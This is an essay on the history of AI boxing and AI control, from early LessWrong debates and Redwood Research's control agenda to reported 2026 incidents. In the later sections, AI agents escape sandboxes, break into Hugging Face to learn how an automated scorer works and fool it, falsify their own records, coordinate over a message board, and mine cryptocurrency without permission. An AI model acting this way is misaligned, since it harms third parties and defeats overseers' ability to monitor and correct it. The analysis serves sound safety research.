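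That August Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, posted a question on LessWrong titled *Boxing*. It began, "Labs should do 'boxing,' I hear." He was confused about which systems this applied to and what the companies should do. He had heard of watching for unusual behaviour, limiting how fast data could leave and setting traps, and asked what he should read. One person answered, mainly to point out that developers can't disconnect a model from all networks while they train it to search the web and use outside services.

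People did recommend imperfect boxes, and many experts agreed with them in principle. But seven years after Babcock and colleagues called for standards, someone who followed the companies closely still couldn't find out what to ask them for. The charge that the community gave up too early is much stronger if it means that supporters of boxing never turned the idea into a specific demand.

### Would companies have listened?

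Companies did restrict their models to some extent. OpenAI's limits on plugins are a partial box of the light kind that Babcock and colleagues thought developers would accept. *GPT-4 Plugs In* quotes OpenAI's admission that cutting its code tool off from the internet made it less useful, but the company considered this "the right initial tradeoff".

Keeping chatbots offline altogether would have had much greater drawbacks. GPT-4 had almost no information about events after September 2021, and Mowshowitz wrote that for many purposes this destroyed most or all of its value. He was already using Perplexity, an AI search engine, or Google's chatbot Bard for those purposes. If only OpenAI had kept its chatbot offline, it would have lost users like him to those products, and people would have connected models to the internet anyway. OpenAI would also have had to restrict its API, since customers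 could use it to connect the models themselves.

For these reasons, the suggested delay of a year or two looks optimistic unless the leading companies had all held back together. Schuett and colleagues held a workshop with 21 of the invited experts, who named this obstacle. A company may be willing to give up profit for safety only if its rivals do the same, and each may believe that a less responsible rival will get ahead. Antitrust law can make it risky for competitors to agree on restraint. The 24 company employees who rated the statement about containment supported it slightly less than the 22 other respondents, averaging 1.25 against 1.41 on a scale from −2 to 2. A gap this small in such a small sample could be chance, and it is much easier to agree with a statement anonymously than to delay a product.

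Some evidence supports the idea that the old arguments against boxes discouraged developers from trying them. Hilton's view that only severe restrictions help is close to what the commenter on Mowshowitz's post described. But Christiano had defended WebGPT for a different reason: he preferred a weaker model with good tools to a stronger one without them. People like him had already considered boxing, so a campaign for it would have had to persuade them that they were wrong.

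A law could have applied to every company at once. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with the safety community, wrote in 2022 that people most often asked him why the movement didn't do more to slow the companies down. He noted that regulation had effectively stopped other industries, such as genetically modified crops in the European Union and nuclear power in the United States. Yet most people in the movement weren't campaigning for similar regulation. Nobody knows how companies would have responded to that pressure, because they never faced it. If standards take as long to establish as Babcock and colleagues expected, a campaign would have had to start around 2016, when there was no product to restrict and few politicians would have seen the point.

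### Several imperfect layers

Two later posts tried to reopen the question. Reuven Falkovich asked on LessWrong why people treated containment as impossible but alignment as merely very difficult. If a superintelligence could find a flaw in a box that nobody had foreseen, its aims could also be wrong in a way nobody had foreseen. Falkovich found it hard to imagine a foolproof version of either, and preferred to combine imperfect versions of both. He also saw practical advantages in containment. Experts from different fields could each contribute a layer, and the AI would have to get through all of them. Developers, including foreign ones, might agree to add safeguards to their hardware even if they would never agree to stop work on AI.

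One reason given in the thread for the difference in treatment is that an AI will want to leave its box almost by definition, whereas it has no prior preference about which goals it is given. This argument supports alignment in the long run, since a box may have to withstand deliberate attacks for as long as it is in use. The argument doesn't help developers who have a model now and can't tell what its aims are.

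In February 2025 Oliver Kuperman made a similar case in *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*. Most of his safeguards concerned the gatekeepers. Companies could screen and train them, have them work in shifts so nobody talked to the AI for too long, and give the people who talked to it no power to release it. He thought governments would have to impose this, as they do with nuclear power stations. He also argued that "even partial containment buys time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic".

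Kuperman's contrast is too sharp. A partly contained superintelligence could also be catastrophic, and a partly aligned chatbot is an ordinary product that mostly does what people want. How much protection partial containment or partial alignment gives depends on how capable the AI is. One commenter, who had once written up a scheme with many layers of boxing, thought most of its ideas were unlikely to work any more, because companies now ran many copies of each model and anyone could download some other models.

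The value of adding layers also depends on why they fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI is capable enough to defeat every layer its keepers can build, and that otherwise each layer independently has a 10% chance of failing. A single layer then fails 14.5% of the time, and three layers all fail 5.1% of the time. People who reject every safeguard that has a flaw give up this large improvement. But a fourth layer would reduce the risk only to about 5.0%. To get below 5%, the keepers would have to build a less capable AI or one that would not try to get out.

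### When a box could make things worse

Christiano had worried that people who trusted a box would tolerate a more intelligent AI inside it. A climber who is certain to fall at some point, and whose equipment can only delay the fall, is safer without the equipment, because she will fall from two metres and bruise an ankle instead of falling from thirty. If a box also only delays an accident, developers are better off without one, because they will have their first serious accident while their AI is still weak.

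Suppose an accident would do 1 unit of damage this year, 10 next year and 100 the year after. A box that is certain to fail in the third year replaces an accident that does 1 unit of damage with one that does 100. It is worth having only if the extra time gives developers a better than 99% chance of making the AI safe before the box fails.

This calculation assumes that people learn from the first accident and prevent later ones. If an accident still happens every year, the harm without a box comes to 111, and the box is the better choice. The reactions to Bing's chatbot and the plugins are not encouraging, since companies kept connecting more capable models to more services after the early failures.

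Developers can also learn the lesson without the accident if they box an AI and notice when it tries to escape. The person who had asked in the earlier thread why everyone had given up on boxing thought this might be the difference between having a fire alarm and not having one. Developers would still have to respond to the alarm, and a company with a popular product and close rivals would have strong reasons to treat the escape attempt as a bug, fix it and carry on.

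## The case for and against control of AIs one does not trust

In December 2023 Redwood Research, a small non-profit in Berkeley, published experiments on getting useful programming work from a language model that might be trying to sabotage the work. Redwood called the subject AI control, meaning the study of whether developers can safely get useful work from a capable AI even if it is misaligned. This is much narrower than the old "control problem".

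Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt made the general case for control in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). They were mainly worried about scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and behaves well until it has a chance to gain power. Alignment is meant to prevent scheming, and control is meant to prevent serious harm if an AI schemes anyway, so a schemer could cause a catastrophe only if both failed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought control deserved at least roughly as much investment as alignment.

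Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected resistance from people who had worried about an AI takeover for years. These people had often heard machine-learning researchers new to the danger suggest restraints as a reason for optimism, and had learned to reject the suggestion. Shlegeris and Greenblatt agreed that such proposals usually failed, because they did not account for the possibility that many capable AIs would work together to evade detection. But they thought a company that made a serious effort could do much better.

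Language models had made this easier to believe. While powerful AI seemed decades away, people could reasonably think mostly about superintelligence, which no restraint was likely to hold. By 2023 AIs were already doing useful work, long before they could plausibly defeat their makers, and few people expected the companies to wait until somebody had solved alignment.

Researchers could also start work on control immediately. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu pointed out that organisations have long experience of guarding secrets from their own staff. Researchers can draw on that experience without first settling what deception is. Xu added that control might be easier for AIs to automate, which would help if time were short.

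### How control differs from boxing

In the podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), Greenblatt said that one could rename control "boxing", but that this would be a much worse name. He thought the word suggested a very powerful AI that can do almost nothing, whereas he was imagining AIs of roughly human ability that do most of the research inside an AI company, writing and running code with fairly broad permissions. *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a LessWrong dialogue with Greenblatt, lists safety as the control agenda's first goal and usefulness as its second.

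Much of the protection comes from watching the AI. In the simplest arrangement, a weaker AI checks what the stronger one does and refers a small share of its actions to people for review. If people review one action in a thousand, and a review takes as long as the action did, the company can get at most a thousand times as much done as those people could alone, or about 19 years of their work in a week. Greenblatt thought a speed-up of 30 to 100 times would already be extremely useful.

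The weaker AI is a kind of guard that the early debate lacked. Vinge's prisoner thought a million times faster than its human masters, whereas one language model can read about as fast as another writes. But people have to be able to trust the guard, which for Redwood means it must be too weak to scheme. Shlegeris was sure that GPT-4 qualified. He said there were only ten people he talked to more than he talked to GPT-4, and its answers about how it would seize power were not very smart. This is informal evidence for a very important assumption, and he wished he had a better answer.

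The old arguments against boxing were mostly about superintelligence, and Redwood largely accepts them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected any practical safeguard to fail against a sufficiently powerful AI, because the people and weaker AIs overseeing it would be far less capable. Bostrom had also considered restraint temporary. Redwood went further and tried to specify which AIs restraint would work on and what those AIs should do in the meantime.

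The main task of the untrusted AIs would be to help make later AIs safe. Under Redwood's plan, unlike the plans Yudkowsky criticised in 2002, the AI doesn't have to convince anyone that it is friendly. It does alignment research for people who treat it as hostile, and they hope to use the results to build a successor that is safe without such controls.

### Why it might work

Redwood's argument can be put in six steps:

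1. Developers can't yet tell whether a capable AI is scheming, because a schemer would behave well when tested.
2. They can find out more reliably what an AI is able to do, including whether it could defeat their safeguards.
3. The first AIs that could greatly reduce the risk from later ones will be dangerous without safeguards.
4. Those AIs will probably not be able to defeat the safeguards that a careful company could afford.
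5. Companies can avoid building AIs that could defeat them for long enough to benefit from the work of the ones they have.
6. So companies should put such safeguards in place, and researchers should develop them.

A company tests its safeguards by having its own staff attack them as a scheming AI would. The staff may be less clever than the AI in some ways, but they have months to prepare, know how the safeguards work and can try again after a failure, whereas a single failed attempt may expose the AI. If these tests put the chance that a schemer causes a catastrophe below 1%, Shlegeris and Greenblatt of Redwood think the true figure is probably between 5% and 20%, because the testers may have missed something. If there is a one in four chance that the AI is scheming, the overall risk would be between about 1% and 5%.

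Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is less confident in such tests. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, he argues that nobody knows how to make sure testers have brought out everything a model can do, especially at vague tasks such as sabotaging research. If they underestimate the model, the safeguards may add very little safety. He therefore accepts control as an extra precaution but not as a reason to use a model that developers would otherwise consider too misaligned.

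The easiest claim to accept is that the first very useful AIs will also be dangerous. An AI that can speed up safety research has to plan, write software and understand its situation, and the same abilities would help it act against its makers. It is harder to show that such an AI couldn't also beat the safeguards. Shlegeris and Greenblatt admitted that they couldn't justify this second claim briefly, and that their optimism came from thinking through many cases. Shlegeris compared the work to putting up a fifteen-storey building, which takes a lot of effort but no scientific discovery.

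Redwood thought a wildly superhuman AI would probably defeat control through hacking, persuasion or the manipulation of scientific arguments. It expected these abilities to rise roughly in step with general ability. The persuasion experiments of 2026, in which AI beat champion debaters, are a warning that one of these abilities can get ahead of the AI's general ability. They don't refute the argument, because Redwood was worried about feats that a human team couldn't match even with months of work.

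The claim about time is the most doubtful. In Redwood's example, safety research that would take people 30 years takes one year with AIs that speed it up thirtyfold, plus three months to set up the safeguards. AIs a hundred times faster still would finish the research in four days, but the setup would still take three months, so the company would get its results less than five times sooner, from AIs that might be far more dangerous. This is a good argument against hurrying to build the more powerful AIs. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt also thought that if companies developed AI as fast as possible, the first uncontrollable AI might arrive only six months or a year after the first useful and controllable one. The setup and research in the example take fifteen months, so the plan probably requires companies to slow down as well as guard their AIs.

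### Bad research without bad intentions

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that control deals with a small part of the danger. He thought that people were much more likely to die because of a later superintelligence than because of the first useful AIs. In his view, the early AIs' most important job would be to work out how to align that superintelligence, and they could fail at this without scheming.

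In the story he thought most likely, a company asks an AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", an answer that looks right at first glance but is wrong. The company's researchers can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, so they convince themselves that it is correct and go ahead. In one variation, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, somebody examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but that doesn't show that its solution works.

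Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits but a poor argument for giving it less than, say, 20% of all safety research. He argued that escape or large-scale sabotage by early AIs would make everything else harder, and might push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. He also counted getting honest research out of a scheming AI as part of control, but agreed that getting good research out of an AI that isn't scheming was a different problem.

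A commenter used invented numbers to compare spending on control with spending on alignment. In the example, people have a 90% chance of surviving the early AIs and a 1% chance of then surviving superintelligence, so their overall chance is 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on control raises the first figure to 95% and the overall chance to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment instead raises the second figure to 2% and the overall chance to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth the money. On these numbers control is not worthless, but the first billion should clearly go to alignment, which is close to Wentworth's point.

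The numbers could easily favour control if the early stage were more dangerous. Wentworth thought a 2% to 20% chance of successful scheming by early AIs was sensible, which is high enough to justify substantial work. About eight months later, he wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement but had not argued it out. He expected scheming by early AIs to be unlikely or easier to fix than the other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite.

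His objection is most damaging to the hope that AIs' work will make later AIs safe, because control measures that stop an AI from deliberately doing bad research can't make its honest research good. Defenders of control in the same discussion proposed a less ambitious goal than making superintelligence safe. The AIs would help to produce trustworthy successors that could take over from human safety researchers without being superintelligent. People could check progress towards that goal more easily, but they would still have to decide when to trust the successors without control measures.

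### A reason to carry on?

Another commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that companies could use controlled AIs to build superintelligence faster as well as to make it safe. If both kinds of research sped up equally, safety research would be no closer to catching up. The commenter wanted supporters of control to say openly that their strategy also needed a pause. Shlegeris answered that the objection applied to most alignment plans that didn't include a pause, and that control had never been presented as a complete plan.

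Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop, and they think plans to use dangerous AIs for good ends are part of the problem. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* imagines an AI that may speak only to Alice. If she builds inventions for it that she doesn't understand, the AI can act in the world through her, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the same site, argues that an AI capable enough to do alignment research would already need to be aligned.

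Neither page mentions AI control by name, but if that last claim is right, Redwood's plan fails. Redwood agrees that such an AI would be dangerous but thinks it could be guarded. The example of Alice doesn't settle the disagreement, because it assumes that she can't understand what she is building. Redwood's AIs would mostly do the kind of research people already do, much of which people can check. People would be in Alice's position if the AIs produced a truly alien invention, or a theory of superintelligence that nobody could test.

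Yudkowsky and Soares also report hearing senior people in AI suggest that a superhumanly persuasive AI could talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. They suspected that these people "just wanted some justification for racing ahead". A company could also use control to justify racing ahead, by citing its safeguards whenever somebody asked it to stop.

Redwood's essay recommends that companies put off wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker AIs can do the important work, and suggests that regulation or treaties could require control. It counts catching an AI misbehaving as a success, because the evidence would make it easier for a company to justify shutting the AI down and warning others. But it also accepts that a company might sometimes have to use models it knew to be catastrophically misaligned, for example if not using them carried enormous risks. A company that believes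 a less careful rival is close behind is likely to think it is in that situation.

Jan Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, control may prevent the moderately large accidents that would alarm people into acting, and leave only minor incidents and complete takeovers. Kulveit argued that societies already have many ways to resist a single would-be ruler, so an AI that broke out too early would probably lose, and people would learn from the attempt.

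This repeats the earlier argument about the box that delays an accident, but gives a better reason to expect people to survive the accident. Supporters of control doubt that a scheming AI would make a mistake that warned people. It might wait until it had a good chance of winning, or sabotage research for years without alarming anyone. A commenter on Wentworth's post added that governments would find it hard to act cautiously while negotiating with an escaped AI that might be attacking them with biological weapons. The worry about losing warnings also applies to partial success in alignment, which would prevent accidents too. Still, a foiled escape can replace a real accident as a warning only if the company makes it public and other people believe that it wasn't staged.

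### Treating AIs as adversaries

Filan told his guests that some of this sounded like slavery, and asked whether they were "the baddies". Shlegeris said that assuming the worst was mainly a method, and that he expected AIs to deserve people's trust. He also proposed paying AIs. A company could promise an AI a share of its equity, then examine the records ten years later, when people would understand AIs better, and pay if the AI had never tried to betray the company.

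Shlegeris and Greenblatt also argued that people can bargain with the AIs they most need to guard. An AI that can scheme must be able to choose its words and actions to suit its own aims, so it can also say whether it accepts the work and the pay. Something inside an AI might suffer without being able to say so, but then it couldn't plot a rebellion either. Greenblatt regarded this as a serious ethical problem that other approaches to safety share.

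The payment proposal depends on trust in both directions. Like Bostrom's AI that collected secret numbers, an AI offered equity would cooperate only if it believed its makers would pay. Control makes that harder to believe, because it involves testing how AIs behave in invented situations. An AI that has met many false opportunities has reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another. Redwood Research published posts in 2025 on being honest with AIs and on cooperating with unaligned ones, so its staff were evidently aware of the difficulty.

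The commenter who wanted a pause also feared that "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus" for misaligned AIs would be a moral horror. The commenter might have accepted it to save the world, but doubted it would work. Someone on Redwood's side replied that control mostly frustrates an AI's wish to take over, and that people should try to learn an AI's other wishes and satisfy them. The respondent conceded that control would weaken an AI's bargaining position, but said that if an AI didn't want the work at any wage the company would pay, the situation would be bad with or without control.

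Shlegeris called humanity's approach to the rights of AIs "objectively unacceptably sloppy" and put the chance of something drastically worse than factory farming at perhaps a couple of per cent. Greenblatt wasn't sure he agreed, but he thought carrying on would be much more troubling once developers had caught an AI and knew that its wishes conflicted with theirs.

### How far the idea had spread by 2026

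Companies found some parts of control easy to accept. Leike noted that many already used automatic monitors to catch customers misusing their models, so monitoring the model itself for suspicious behaviour was not a big change. He thought it was cheap and had basically no downside. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a long account of its approach to safety. It would try to build aligned models and, as a second line of defence, use monitoring and limits on access to reduce the harm if a model turned out to be misaligned.

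Governments also took up AI control. In January 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood published a sketch of how a company might argue that its safeguards would hold against a scheming model. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in AI control and in research on understanding models and making them more robust. The plan used "control" more loosely than Redwood does, and aimed at least as much at making AI reliable enough for defence.

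Control researchers now have a yearly conference. Redwood Research's *AI Control* says their work becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests, because developers then find it harder to establish that a model is trustworthy. In *White-box Methods for AI Control* (Nanda, 2025), Neel Nanda and Redwood's Josh Clymer discussed the difficulty of putting control systems into practice inside AI companies and the need to win support there by showing practical benefits.

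The resources that control requires are one likely obstacle. Redwood Research guessed that by the time AI had doubled the speed of a company's work, keeping its models under control might take 10% of the company's resources. In its 2024 essay, Redwood asked companies to consider committing to control for every model that might be capable of scheming, including those used only by their own staff, until they had an extremely solid argument that the model was aligned. Neither Google DeepMind's account nor the two government documents contained that commitment.

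## How the early predictions compare with what happened

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a research group that tests AI models. They studied how OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and attacked another company, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes. People can use their findings and the companies' own reports to check several predictions from the old debate against real escapes.

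### The Mythos episode and the July breach

In April 2026 Anthropic described a test of an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. Because the simulated user had asked for the escape, it is evidence of ability but only weak evidence of any tendency to leave. However, the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. It did not show that it could reach its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and without those it could not have run independently of Anthropic.

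In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left their sandbox without being asked to, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on 21 July and called the incident unprecedented.

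METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and found that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hugging Face initially said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

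OpenAI initially thought the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any task, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it out. The hardest 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed. OpenAI concluded that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible.

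Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. So the record includes one case in which agents broke out of a box, as well as these two, in which the models already had internet access.

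The table sets five early expectations against these events. Some of them were explicit forecasts, and others were assumptions behind a proposal.

| Expectation | Early source | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will seek freedom and resources as means to other goals | Omohundro, 2008 | Agents sought both, mainly to pass tests |
| An AI will persuade its guard to release it | Yudkowsky, 2002 | None of these escapes worked this way |
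| Developers will keep a dangerous AI in a box | Advocates of boxing, about 2002 | Companies sold connected products and used leaky boxes for some tests |
| Only a superintelligence could get out | A common assumption from 2002 onwards | Much weaker systems left ordinary sandboxes |
| The people in charge will notice | Plans for watched boxes, such as Chalmers's in 2010 | OpenAI had warnings but took a week to identify its own agents as the attackers |

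### Freedom and resources as means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would develop some of the same tendencies. An AI whose goal is to win at chess will win more games if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and gets more computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to break into other machines, even though its designers only wanted a chess player. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them.

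The July breach fits the core of this argument well. ExploitGym did not reward agents for reaching the internet or collecting other people's passwords. The agents put great effort into both as a way to do better on the test. The behavior of ROME, an agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, matched Omohundro's wording even more closely. ROME left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Money is useful for almost any goal, although an agent that mines cryptocurrency may not be doing so to fund another goal.

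Other parts of Omohundro's list fit less well. He expected an AI to protect itself, but Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that agents often risked failing their own task to find out something useful to the others. They pressed one another to make these "sacrifices", and several volunteers ended their own runs early. Omohundro's reasoning may still hold, because an agent can drop out without giving up on a result it cares about if a thousand others are also pursuing it. But nobody had given these agents a common goal, and the chess-playing AI in his example acted alone.

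He also thought that an AI would guard its own measure of success against corruption, since a false measure would lead it away from what it wanted. OpenAI's agents spent most of their effort trying to corrupt a scorer, but the scorer was the testers' measure rather than their own, so this doesn't strictly refute him. It suggests that the agents were pursuing a pass mark and treated solving the tasks only as a way to get it.

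A simpler explanation than Omohundro's is that the agents had picked up a habit from being rewarded in training. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some had received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and earned full credit. If habit fully explains the behaviour, better training tasks should largely fix the problem. If Omohundro is right, a capable enough agent will keep rediscovering such behaviour for itself. The breach doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agents had a history of reward and could also have reasoned their way to it.

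### An exit with no guard to persuade

None of the agents talked a person into releasing them. They might have done well at it, since models could out-argue champion debaters by 2026, but no gatekeeper stood between OpenAI's agents and the internet. Yudkowsky's 2002 claim, which was about a mind far beyond any human's, remains untested. The software around the machine failed in July, and participants in the early debate had paid much less attention to it than to the human guard.

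Babcock and colleagues came closer in 2016, when they imagined an AI playing *Super Mario Brothers* that exploits bugs in the game and then bugs in the machine running it. OpenAI's agents did roughly the same thing, starting from a hacking test instead of a game. Babcock and colleagues also wanted containers to keep simultaneous experiments from communicating. OpenAI had meant to keep its 1,200 agents apart, but they cooperated through the message board.

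The agents did use deception and social pressure, but against the scorer and one another. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, agents had falsified part of the record of what they were doing. Cotra notes that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, but that a human investigator might have to rely on the same transcripts. Her team found small, fairly obvious attempts, but she could not rule out more careful ones, which would have been harder to find.

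### What the boxes were like

The prediction that developers would keep a dangerous AI in a box was wrong for products, since companies were connecting their best ones to the web by 2023, but it was partly right for tests. OpenAI described the environment for ExploitGym as "highly isolated", with no direct internet access, but it had left the models a narrow route for installing software.

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test, though he did not know the details of the setup. A reader of Cotra's essay wondered why nobody had just unplugged the machine. The usual answer since Lampson has been that a completely isolated program is awkward to work with. After the breach, OpenAI accepted more of this inconvenience when it tightened its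 infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

The belief that only a superintelligence could escape came partly from how people framed the debate. Yudkowsky's sceptic and Chalmers had both allowed that a box might hold weaker systems, but they were picturing a well-built one. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026) that one of his company's prototypes had got outside a co-founder's home network in 2019 and begun scanning other systems. The prototype was not a superintelligence, but the only barrier it faced was a misconfigured firewall.

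In the old debate, though, "escape" usually meant getting permanently beyond human reach. No known case went that far. Mythos Preview could not access its own weights, and after the July breach OpenAI deactivated its research model and encrypted it. Agents well short of superintelligence can evidently leave a sandbox and do damage. It is still unclear how capable an agent would have to be to stay out while people tried to shut it down.

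### Who noticed

The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games knew who they were talking to. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running many tests at once and staff had trouble watching them all.

OpenAI staff saw parts of what was happening. In May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and saw others reach the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the board, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another internal alarm, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

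Bostrom had warned in 2014 that a tripwire is useless if impatient managers switch the AI back on. In June the alarm worked, but nobody switched the AI off. Axios quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is a problem for the hope that a failed escape could serve as a fire alarm, because the staff who received the first alert had no reason to think it signalled serious danger.

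Anthropic did little better. It found its three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 old test runs. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) found in August while preparing records for METR. With Mythos Preview, the company had introduced a 24-hour testing period before its own staff could use the model as an agent. The testing did not reveal the worst behaviour, which emerged later during monitored use by staff, and Anthropic admitted that it had not understood the risk when it first allowed that use. The monitoring did find a few dozen significant incidents before the wider release.

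Reuters reported in early September that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Even after the attack, people could not read everything the agents had written. The team relied so heavily on AIs to sort the material that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation". One of these AIs was an agent that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. Redwood's plans for control had called for a monitor too weak to scheme, but Greenblatt, its chief scientist, was working to a deadline and used the AIs that were available.

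### A rogue AI or a badly run test?

Many security engineers disliked how newspapers told the story. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had "not gone rogue", because it had done what it was asked to do, although it had cheated. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, saw "preventable security mistakes" and no "autonomous rebellion". Antani said the big laboratories' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. In Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security thought people had probably set up the tests badly, and noted that a dramatic escape makes a company's model look powerful.

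The engineers are right that the sandboxes were badly built. Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at Harvard, was surprised to learn from another OpenAI post that the company had only recently begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. But a badly built sandbox explains only how the agents could leave, not why they did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean that the model had malicious goals of its own. He also rejected the idea that the agents had done as they were told, since breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

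The test itself may have encouraged the agents. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) quotes an analysis of ExploitGym by David Spies. Each task asks the agent to exploit one particular weakness in a system, and an agent that uses a different one fails. According to Spies, the designers had not removed the unintended solutions and relied on an AI judge to disqualify them afterwards. An agent unsure which solution would count could therefore gain from finding out how the judge decided. Alexander thought this explained the agents' behavior but didn't excuse it, since the instructions told them to use the intended method. If training tasks have similar flaws, models may be learning that honest work isn't rewarded.

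Hamiel's suspicion about publicity is reasonable in general, but it fits this case poorly because the incident caused OpenAI more trouble than companies usually accept for publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused training after the incident. OpenAI also delayed a new model, and the Alabama attorney general's office sent it a subpoena.

Shlegeris warned colleagues not to cite the breach as proof that alignment training fails, because he suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models involved any such training. If so, the breach still shows what an unaligned agent does in a weak box. He also wasn't sure that alignment training would have prevented it, since models already on sale often cheat in various ways.

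The two camps' recommendations were more alike than their language suggests. Antani and Evan Peña, of the security start-up Armadin, recommended treating AI agents like insider threats, with limited permissions and a log of every action. Control researchers had been recommending much the same. Peña also said, in language similar to Omohundro's, that an agent his company had tested would "want to win at all costs".

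### How much did the early writers foresee?

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it, had Anthropic's Claude models assess how well several texts written before 2015 had held up. By his summary, both Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a global risk, drafted in 2006, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* got the problem mostly right and the technology mostly wrong. He also reported that some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, though in AIs unlike the ones Omohundro expected.

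An AI wrote these assessments, and Muehlhauser had not vetted them, though he had asked it to check its own work. He also chose the texts, including a 2013 conversation he had taken part in. A fairer test would give the same questions to people who dismissed the danger at the time, and would hide the authors' names. The verdict is still plausible. Early writers generally imagined a program with a goal that somebody had written, but the models that arrived had learned from human text and then from rewards.

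Alexander thought the breach was about the most predictable thing that could have happened. He was puzzled when Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like it. But Cotra, who had worked on these risks for years, listed five things she had got badly wrong when she joined the investigation. She had expected a few agents to have broken out separately in search of the answers, but not hundreds to have organised themselves, helped one another to their own disadvantage and worked on altering their own records.

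How predictable the breach was therefore depends on how specific the prediction had to be. Many people foresaw that an AI would break rules to reach a goal. Fewer considered that many AIs might cooperate, although Shlegeris and Greenblatt warned in 2024 that most proposed restraints ignored this possibility. Hardly anyone seems to have predicted that more than a thousand agents would work together to deceive an exam marker.

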